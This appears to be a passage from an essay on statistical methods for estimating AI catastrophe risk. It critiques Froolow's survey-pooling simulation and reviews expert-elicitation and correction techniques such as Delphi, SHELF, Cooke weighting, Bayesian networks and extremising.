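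There is still a case for pooling the steps first. An engineer may know a lot about whether safe systems are hard to build and very little about how governments would respond to a disaster, so her total may be less reliable than her answer to one step. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) develops a method of this kind, in which a group first pools its probabilities for basic events and then uses the results to constrain the probabilities of events that depend on those. Under various assumptions, this leads to linear pooling of the basic events. An analyst who applies the method to a chain still has to account for the links between steps, or she will repeat the mistake that produced 40%.

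### Froolow's simulation

Froolow pooled the answers to his survey in a more unusual way. For each of the six steps, his spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. Each simulated chain therefore mixed answers from up to six people.

Just over half of the simulated chains had a total below 3%, and about 5% had a total of 50% or more. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65% and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. Froolow used the geometric mean as his headline estimate. The choice was important for his contest entry because the Future Fund, whose own estimate was 15%, had named 3% as low enough to change its plans.

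The two versions of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* give the same figures of 23.2%, 18.7% and 1.6%, and the same number of simulations. In one, Froolow calls the 1.6% a "geometric mean" without saying what he averaged, but in the other he makes clear that he used odds. He writes in both conclusions that a simple average would be perhaps 15%, but his own simulation gave 9.65%. The 1.6% is an approximation because his computer could not take the 5,000th root of such a small product, a problem he could have avoided by averaging the logarithms.

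In reply to readers, Froolow also worked out several totals that the essay leaves out. The table puts them beside his main results.

| What the analyst pools | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | not given | 23.2% |
| Answers to each step, before multiplying | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Each person's own chained total | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Totals of randomly mixed chains | 9.65% | 1.6% |

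Some respondents skipped questions, so small differences between the rows may not mean anything. The large differences come from the pooling rule and from whether the analyst kept each person's answers together.

### What random mixing does

Mixing people's answers breaks up consistent views. Suppose one respondent answers 10% at all six steps and another answers 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each step from either person at random gives 64 equally likely chains. Two of them match a real respondent's answers. The other 62 contain at least one answer of 10%, so their totals are all below 10%, and the average over all 64 is 2.6%.

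The same thing happened in the survey to a lesser degree. Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave answers below 10%, for a total of 19 such answers. Mixing spreads these answers across more chains, so at least 37% of the simulated chains should contain one. The arithmetic mean drops from 17.3% for respondents' own totals to 9.65% for the simulated chains.

Froolow wrote that his method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but he didn't think the correlations in his data were strong enough to overturn the result. He found more positive correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment step. He estimated that mixing might have lowered the result by about half, which he considered tolerable when the answers span several orders of magnitude. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that many totals are low, but a weaker one of the headline figure, because halving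 or doubling an estimate near 3% determines which side of the Future Fund's threshold it falls on.

The simulation was also unnecessary for finding the arithmetic mean. When draws are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so Froolow could have averaged the answers to each step and multiplied the six results. He later did this and got 9.74%. The simulation gave 9.65%, and the difference is no larger than one would expect from chance in 5,000 draws.

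### Why the geometric mean is so low

Froolow explained the 1.6% by saying that high answers in a chain cannot make up for a very low one. This is true of any single chain, but it doesn't lower the arithmetic mean, because a few chains with high totals exactly offset the many with low ones.

The geometric mean treats the two kinds of chain differently because it averages logarithms. A total can fall to one in a million or lower but can never rise above 100%, so very low totals pull the average down further than high totals can pull it up. If four people answer 90%, 90%, 90% and 1%, the arithmetic mean is 68%, while the geometric mean of the four probabilities is 29%. This gap compounds over a chain. If the geometric mean is about a quarter below the arithmetic mean at each of six steps, the total is about six times lower, which is roughly the ratio of 9.65% to 1.6%.

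Pooling odds has the opposite effect when most answers are high, as they were at Froolow's individual steps. There it moved the pooled answers towards 100%, so his chained total was 18.7%, whereas the arithmetic means multiply to only 9.74%. The same rule lowered his estimate when he applied it to the totals. An analyst who used the arithmetic mean throughout would have seen almost no change, but Froolow's estimate fell from 18.7% to 1.6%, which he presented as the effect of taking uncertainty into account.

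The 2.3% in the table also gives a better measure of how far people's direct estimates exceeded their own chained totals. Pooled by the same rule, the direct estimates came to 23.2%, about thirteen times as high in odds. Rounding explains part of this gap. A respondent whose answers multiply to one in a million would probably write 0% or 1% for her direct estimate, and Froolow changed every 0% to 1%. Three such people would nearly double the gap. The rest of the gap could come from under-conditioning, routes outside the chain, or direct estimates that were too high.

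### The comparison with alien civilisations

Froolow took his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem almost certain to exist, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. Researchers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. Most use a single best guess for each factor and ignore its uncertainty.

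Sandberg and colleagues show the problem with an invented example. In it, the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

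"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" repeatedly drew one published estimate at random for each factor in the Drake equation and multiplied them. The average of the results was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of the draws gave fewer than one. Someone who looked only at the average would be very surprised by an empty galaxy, even though these estimates make it fairly likely.

Uncertainty matters here because all the stars share the same unknown factors. In the invented example, the average chance of a civilisation at any one star is one in a billion with or without the uncertainty. But the uncertainty changes the chance that no star has a civilisation, which happens when the shared factors are very low.

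The AI question concerns one outcome for humanity, so it resembles asking whether a single star has a civilisation, where uncertainty about the factors makes no difference to the answer. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is 18%. But if a coin toss decides whether there are no civilisations or 10 billion, the average of 5 billion describes neither possibility.

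Sandberg and colleagues also do not use a geometric mean to get their probability of an empty galaxy. In principle, the probability is the chance of an empty galaxy averaged over every possible number of civilisations, which is an arithmetic mean. They approximate it with the share of draws below one civilisation, because the two figures differ by only about a percentage point.

### The dispute over the 1.6%

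The essay won one of the $25,000 third prizes in a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy. The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Many readers disputed the headline figure in particular, because the Future Fund had asked for probabilities that people would be willing to bet on.

A probability used for betting should be the arithmetic mean of the possible probabilities. For example, a chain's first step might have a 50% chance and its second either a 2% or a 98% chance, with each equally likely. The whole chain then has either a 1% or a 49% chance, and the mean is 25%. A bet that wins $80 if the outcome happens and loses $20 otherwise gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9%, and anyone who relied on it would expect to lose $11 and turn the bet down.

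Froolow's own results show the same problem. About 5% of his simulated chains had totals of at least 50%. If those chains are worlds that people might live in, as he describes them, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the risk, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6%.

An analyst who wants to pool opinions with the geometric mean should apply it to the respondents' own totals, which gives 2.3%, rather than to the simulated chains. The geometric mean has done well at pooling real forecasts, but those came from people who had considered the whole question, and most of the simulated chains represent views that nobody held.

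Froolow replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, and he withdrew a footnote in which he had tried to connect it to fair betting odds. He said his main point was about the distribution, because any single figure hides the fact that the risk is probably below 3% but might be very high. He thought funders should put much more effort into finding out which.

He illustrated this with a house that may have faulty wiring. Houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year, and all others have a 1% chance. A buyer who thinks there is an 18% chance that the bad electrician wired her house faces an overall risk of about 10% a year. That number is right for a bet but a poor guide to what she should do. She should find out who wired the house, then sell or rewire it if the risk is 50%, and stop worrying if it is 1%.

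This is a good argument for studying distributions, but Froolow's survey measures the wrong one, because how much respondents disagree with each other can be very different from how uncertain each of them is about the world. Two people may both write 50%, one because she thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss that nobody can influence or predict, and the other because she thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and can't tell which. Research could help only the second person, yet the simulation treats their answers as identical. If all 42 respondents had written 50% at every step for the second reason, the simulation would have shown no uncertainty.

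Froolow accepted part of this, writing that his headline described what people interested in AI risk believe and would be wrong to the extent that they are wrong. To check the method, he gave the simulation Carlsmith's answers with random changes of up to 1%. It returned almost exactly Carlsmith's total, so the low figures come from the spread of the answers, not from a fault in the spreadsheet. Merging steps to shorten the chain to four also hardly changed the geometric mean.

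The estimate was less robust to removing extreme answers. When a reader asked about this, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers at each step, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He called this an important limitation that he had overlooked. The people who gave the very low answers may be right, but the 1.6% estimate depends heavily on about one answer in ten. It also depends on his decision to count 0% as 1%, since counting it as 0.01% would have lowered the estimate further.

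## Elicitation methods and corrections that reduce the errors

A one-off survey like Froolow's gives respondents no chance to discuss the questions or revise their answers, so the analyst can only correct the answers afterwards. Researchers in fields such as nuclear safety instead recruit and brief a panel, then take its members through rounds of estimates under a written procedure. Most of these procedures are designed to reduce overconfidence and pressure to agree, so any effect on answers near fifty percent or on conditioning is incidental.

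### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The oldest of these procedures is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts read a briefing and, without consulting each other, write down a probability and their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons behind unusual answers, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months (Lorenz and Fritz, *Scalable Delphi*, 2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two.

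Delphi can either remove fifty-fifty responses or spread them. If three of ten experts write 50 because they have no idea and the others write 90, the median is 90, which gives the three a good reason to revise their answers. If seven have no idea, the median is 50, and the three who know something learn that they are the outliers. Having experts write down their reasons partly protects against this. It also lets a facilitator see when someone rating Carlsmith's fifth step is still reasoning about today's companies instead of assuming the earlier steps have happened, although nothing in the procedure makes experts imagine those steps.

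IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a variant with two rounds. Experts answer alone, discuss everyone's answers with a facilitator, and answer again alone. The analyst then combines the second answers. Experts don't have to agree, because the discussion is only for sharing evidence and settling what the question means. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the discussion improves accuracy, and describes a pilot study that used IDEA to examine whether AI helps criminals create malware. On the first question, one expert answered 75% while the others answered between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert answered 30%. The researchers still had to exclude two participants who had misread the question.

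Under IDEA, experts can also give the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the truth lies between them. This is meant to reduce overconfidence. Falconer and colleagues report that as few as 65% of experts' 95% ranges contained the true value. A range can also help show whether an answer of 50 means "I don't know", because someone with no idea should give a very wide range. This test is unreliable, though, since many of the people who answered 50 in Mandel and Irwin's experiment gave the same number for both ends.

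In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts agree on one probability curve instead of having their judgements averaged. They first write down their own judgements, then discuss them and settle on a curve that should describe what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Software draws the fitted curve at once, so experts can see what their answers imply. Some of Froolow's respondents had beliefs with two peaks, which a curve could have recorded but a single answer of 50 could not.

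SHELF also has a procedure for linked quantities. Experts agree on a curve for the first quantity, then on a curve for the second at several values of the first. In Carlsmith's chain, they could judge disempowerment separately after an AI failure that cost $1 trillion and after one that cost $20 trillion. This takes more work than a single conditional question, but it shows when an expert ignores the condition, because her answers stay the same.

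There is little evidence on how much SHELF improves accuracy. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, explain that testing such tools is expensive because many senior experts must do complex work with unfamiliar systems. They also report that only a tiny fraction of people who build probabilistic models use them.

### Cooke's performance weighting

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, to which the researchers know the answers and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The three values create four bands, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. To measure how far an expert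 departs from this, the analyst calculates

D = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)

where s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers in each band. With N questions, her calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND. Her weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, and it is zero if the score falls below a cut-off.

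Suppose there are twenty test questions. An expert whose four bands contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the answers scores 0.62. An overconfident expert with five answers in each band scores 0.00014, so she has almost no influence on the result.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting on 33 past studies, setting the weights with some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and precision.

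Suitable test questions are scarce for AI catastrophe. Researchers could ask about next year's chip production or benchmark scores, but someone who forecasts those well may have no special insight into how governments respond to a disaster. The test also rewards good ranges for quantities, whereas estimating a chain requires probabilities for single events. An expert could pass the test and still answer 50% for a step she knew nothing about. The method also doesn't help with conditioning unless the test questions are conditional too.

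### Conditional probabilities for Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events with arrows from each event to those it directly affects, and a probability for each event under every combination of its direct causes. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with five needs 32. If each of Carlsmith's six steps depended directly on all the earlier ones, the network would need 63 probabilities. Carlsmith's chain needs only six, because it estimates each step only for the case where all the earlier ones have happened.

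Experts often dislike giving so many numbers. To help them, Renooij and Witteman (1999), in *Talking probabilities*, designed a scale with numbers on one side of a vertical line and words on the other. They asked 53 people which probability words they commonly used, kept the seven most common of the 144 expressions they received, and added "undecided" to mean fifty-fifty. That label could cause trouble in a survey about AI because it invites people with no opinion to choose the middle of the scale. Replacing numbers with words altogether also has a drawback. In research that Renooij and Witteman review, people were more overconfident when they used words, although they chose 50% much more often than the equivalent words.

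*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for unprecedented risks, partly because experts can give ranges instead of single numbers. But most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. One reason is the work needed to model dependence, since ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be related. Jackson and colleagues think independence is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at creating malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

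Adding a shared cause to the network can save much of this work. In the earlier example with two possible worlds, a respondent could give the probability that alignment is hard, then the probability of each of the six steps if it is hard and if it is easy, for a total of thirteen numbers. Because the steps are independent within each world, she never has to imagine several earlier steps at once. Her answers give 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or 26.6%, which is the correct total. The method depends on the analyst having found the right shared cause.

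### Step-by-step models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, has built chains of this kind for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine types of attack. The models estimate yearly economic damage, which is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, but an attack also requires several steps to succeed in turn. The table compares the pilot study with the only full model that human experts worked on, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies.

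| | Pilot study | Ransomware model |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 20 invited; 7 answered every question; 2 excluded | 43 invited; 9 took part |
| Format | One two-hour workshop | Two rounds of estimates, with an online discussion between them |
| Subject | One step, creating malware | Ten factors, including the steps of the attack, the number of attackers and the damage |
| Question | How likely is success if a certain task is the hardest the AI can solve? | The value of each factor at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates per expert |
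| Dependence | Experts assumed the attackers had completed the earlier steps | Experts conditioned each attack step on the previous one and on the AI's ability |

In the pilot, the researchers told experts that attackers without AI had a 25% chance of success. For the easiest task, all the final answers in the published table are between 25.5% and 30%. The experts may have been right that such a weak AI would hardly help, but the baseline may also have anchored their answers. An accurate baseline is a better anchor than 50%, but nobody has one for the disempowerment of humanity.

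Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would simply accept the baseline probabilities he was given. They falsified three of the twelve, along with the written reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of data on past attacks.

The ransomware model's conditioning may have a weakness. Murray and colleagues argue that experts need to condition each step only on the previous one, because an attack fails if any step fails. This is correct if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, as when a burglar cannot reach the safe without first getting through the door. But the steps in the model do not have to follow the order of the attack, so an expert may suppose only that the previous step succeeded. In the two-world example, an expert who does this gives 82% at every step after the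 first, for a total of 18.5% instead of the correct 26.6%. Conditioning on the AI's ability should reduce this error, because ability affects success at many of the steps.

The simulation takes all the values in each simulated chain from the same expert, so it avoids one of the problems in Froolow's, which mixes different people's views. It still leaves out some links between values, for example that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed.

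Even specialists sometimes ignored what they had been told. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. We would expect the second pattern from someone who ignores the condition, and the researchers could see it only because they had asked the same question at each level. A survey about AI catastrophe could check for this pattern by varying the severity of the earlier steps.

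For the other eight models, the researchers had AI systems play the experts. On the ransomware model, the AI systems' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. AI panels cost little enough that researchers can use them to test many versions of a question before any human sees it.

### Rewriting the questions

One such test showed how easily a respondent can misread a condition. Lorenz and Fritz gave AI panels the questions from the ransomware study, including one about how much a victim pays if it pays a ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000. Most of the AI panellists wrongly started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. An analyst who then multiplied by the payment rate would have counted that rate twice. After the researchers stated the condition explicitly,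 one AI panel's answers stayed within 6% of the human median, and the other's started close to it.

Respondents may need more than one explicit sentence about the scenario. Participants in Murray and colleagues' pilot wanted to know how strong the victim's defences were, how skilled the criminals were at using AI, and how much time they had. The researchers concluded that scenarios need much more detail. A survey about a chain of steps leading to AI catastrophe could describe a world in which the earlier steps have happened before asking about the next one. But if the description says that a trillion-dollar failure began in a Chinese laboratory in 2040, respondents will judge that particular failure instead of the full range the step covers.

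Training could also help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes calibration training as especially important for experts on biological weapons, who have no equivalent of the incident databases used in cybersecurity and so must rely more on reasoning about attacks that have not occurred. The same should apply to experts on AI catastrophe. Respondents could practise on short chains of conditions with known answers and see how much they had adjusted their estimates for each condition.

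A printed scale reduces the spike at 50 but may not remove the uninformative answers behind it. Two other changes might do more. Since people write 50 less often about a population than about one person, a survey could ask in how many worlds out of 100 the next step would follow. Nobody appears to have tested this wording for AI risk. A facilitator could also check a 50 with the probability wheel that Falconer and colleagues describe. The expert chooses between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if a spinner lands on a grey area. The facilitator changes the size of the grey area until the expert finds the two bets equally attractive. For a later step, the bet would be called off if an earlier step failed. The method is limited because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

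Asking experts for both the probability of each step and the total probability is useful if the survey records their first answers before showing them the product of the step probabilities. They can then say which number they would change and why. Randomising which question comes first would show how much the order affects the answers.

Reversed wording works best with separate groups, because one person asked both questions can subtract her first answer from 100%. Suppose one group gives a step an 80% chance of happening, and another gives it a 35% chance of not happening. The answers add up to 115%, so the wording has shifted them by a combined fifteen points. The second group's answer implies a 65% chance of happening, and averaging the two gives 72.5%. Averaging reduces the effect of the wording, but doesn't correct for a tendency to give answers too close to 50%.

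Finally, respondents need a way to account for routes to harm outside the chain. Bayesian networks normally handle these with a "leak" term, which Murray and colleagues set to zero for simplicity. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current models may give only lower bounds on risk because they omit such routes. Lower bounds can help compare safeguards but are less suited to deciding whether a system is safe enough.

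People tend to underestimate a category called "other", so it may be better to ask what share of catastrophes would pass through every step:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe with every step) / P(every step given catastrophe)

Surveys can ask respondents what share of possible catastrophes would happen through a given chain of steps. If Carlsmith's chain has a 5.1% chance and accounts for three-quarters of possible catastrophes, the full risk is 6.8%. This question makes respondents start from a catastrophe and think back to how it happened, which may bring other routes to mind.

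### Redistributing excess fifties

Once a survey is finished, an analyst can only correct its answers. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues devised two procedures that estimate how many 50s a printed scale would have produced and redistribute the excess. If n people answered, a share f wrote 50, and a share e would have chosen 50 on the scale, the analyst moves n × (f − e) answers. The researchers validated both procedures on some of their own data.

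The overall estimate can depend heavily on how a correction redistributes the excess answers of 50%. Suppose 100 people estimate the probability of a step, 25 answer 50%, and the other 75 average 85%. If only five people would have answered 50% on a response scale, the correction has to move twenty answers. Spreading them evenly from 0 to 100% leaves the average at 76%, while spreading them in the same pattern as the other eighty raises it to 83%. Over six such steps, the averages multiply to 20% in the first case and 32% in the second.

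Redistributing excess 50s is also awkward for a multi-step estimate, because the analyst should multiply each person's own answers before pooling. Some people write 50 repeatedly, and redistributing the excess separately at each step would break up that pattern. Asking respondents what they meant by 50 avoids the problem.

### Coherence weighting

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. In coherence weighting, an analyst asks each person several related questions, adjusts the answers as little as possible to make them coherent, and gives less weight to people whose answers needed more adjustment. If exactly one of m outcomes must happen, the smallest adjustment, measured by squared distance, is

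adjusted pᵢ = pᵢ − (p₁ + … + pₘ − 1)/m

provided that no answer becomes negative.

Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2013) used coherence weighting to improve accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average, and described how it could remedy the fifty-fifty blip. If someone gives each of three competing outcomes a 50% chance, her answers total 150%. The method cuts each answer to 33% and gives her less weight in the average. With only two outcomes, her answers would total 100% and the method would not detect the problem. A survey on Carlsmith's fifth step could therefore ask about three outcomes, such as permanent disempowerment, a partial loss of control, and full recovery.

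Coherence weighting is much less useful against under-conditioning, because an expert who ignores every condition never contradicts herself. The analyst would give her full weight, and would give less to an expert who conditioned properly but made a small arithmetic error.

### Extremising and recalibration

Extremising moves a pooled forecast further from 50%. A common formula averages the log-odds of n people and multiplies the result by a factor d:

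log-odds of the pooled forecast = d × (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n

where x₁ to xₙ are the individual log-odds. A value of d above 1 moves the forecast towards 0% or 100%. Platt scaling is a closely related form of recalibration that also works on a single forecast:

recalibrated log-odds = a + d × reported log-odds

The constant a corrects a tendency to answer too high or too low overall. When a is zero, the correction reverses the shrinkage model used earlier, with d equal to 1/k.

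Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons to extremise. Random errors pull an average towards the middle of the scale, and each forecaster has only part of the group's information. If two people start at 50% and each sees separate evidence that makes an event four times as likely as not, both will say 80%. Their combined evidence supports odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, which is also the result of extremising with d set to 2. If they had both read the same report, 80% would be right. Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters did read the same report, so the second reason applies less to them.

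The Brier score measures the benefit. For one yes-or-no question, it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasters average it over many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, applied Platt scaling to an AI forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater. They found that AI models' forecasts are too close to 50%, so an event that deserves 85% might get 60%. Setting the scaling factor d to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier research, improved the score for the average of ten forecasts per question from 0.1140 to 0.1076. In the same comparison, a factor of 1.72 worked best for human superforecasters, so their forecasts are also too close to 50%.

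In Metaculus's data on AI forecasters, recalibration improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. For scale, raising forecasts from 67% to 80% for events that happen 80% of the time would improve the expected score by (0.80 − 0.67)², or about 0.017.

### Why a correction may not transfer

Scaling fitted to one set of forecasting questions can lose part of its gain on another, even when both sets are ordinary. When Alur and colleagues fitted the scaling to other questions from the same set, the score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1071. Fitting it to a different set improved the score only to 0.1104, about half as much. Questions about the end of human control over AI differ from ordinary forecasting questions much more than these two sets differ from each other.

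A correction can also look good on ordinary questions but be badly wrong for low probabilities. With d at √3, a forecast of 75% becomes 87%, 5% becomes 0.6%, and 0.1% becomes about 1 in 157,000. If 5% were correct, about 50 resolved questions would typically be needed to favour it over 0.6% by 20 to 1. If 0.1% were correct, favouring it over 1 in 157,000 by the same margin would take about 740. Changing one step in a chain from 0.1% to 1 in 157,000 divides the chain's total probability by more than 150, but the same change to a forecast has practically no effect on its Brier score, so an analyst who chooses d to minimise that score learns little about such forecasts.

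Some forecasting teams limit their most confident answers because a single misreading at very high confidence can lower a score by more than many slightly bolder forecasts would raise it. Among the winners of a Metaculus tournament for AI systems in autumn 2025, those that set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts tended to score better.

Stretching the log-odds helps only when the original forecast is on the right side of 50%, as Alur and colleagues point out. This seriously limits its use for under-conditioned answers. Suppose a step has a 30% chance on its own and a 60% chance once the earlier steps have happened. A respondent who ignores the condition writes 30%, and stretching her log-odds by a factor of √3 moves her answer to 19%, further from the correct 60%. Alur and colleagues studied only unconditional questions, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

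Experts estimating AI risk also differ from tournament forecasters and work under different conditions. Tournament forecasters can usually consult recent news and past cases, and they learn from their scores. An expert estimating Carlsmith's fifth step has no past case to consult and will get no score for decades, if ever. She may shrink her answer more than they do because she is less sure, or less because she has a firm theory of how AI will behave. Falconer and colleagues describe statistical models that estimate each expert's bias from her past estimates, but these models require true answers for comparison, which questions about AI catastrophe lack.
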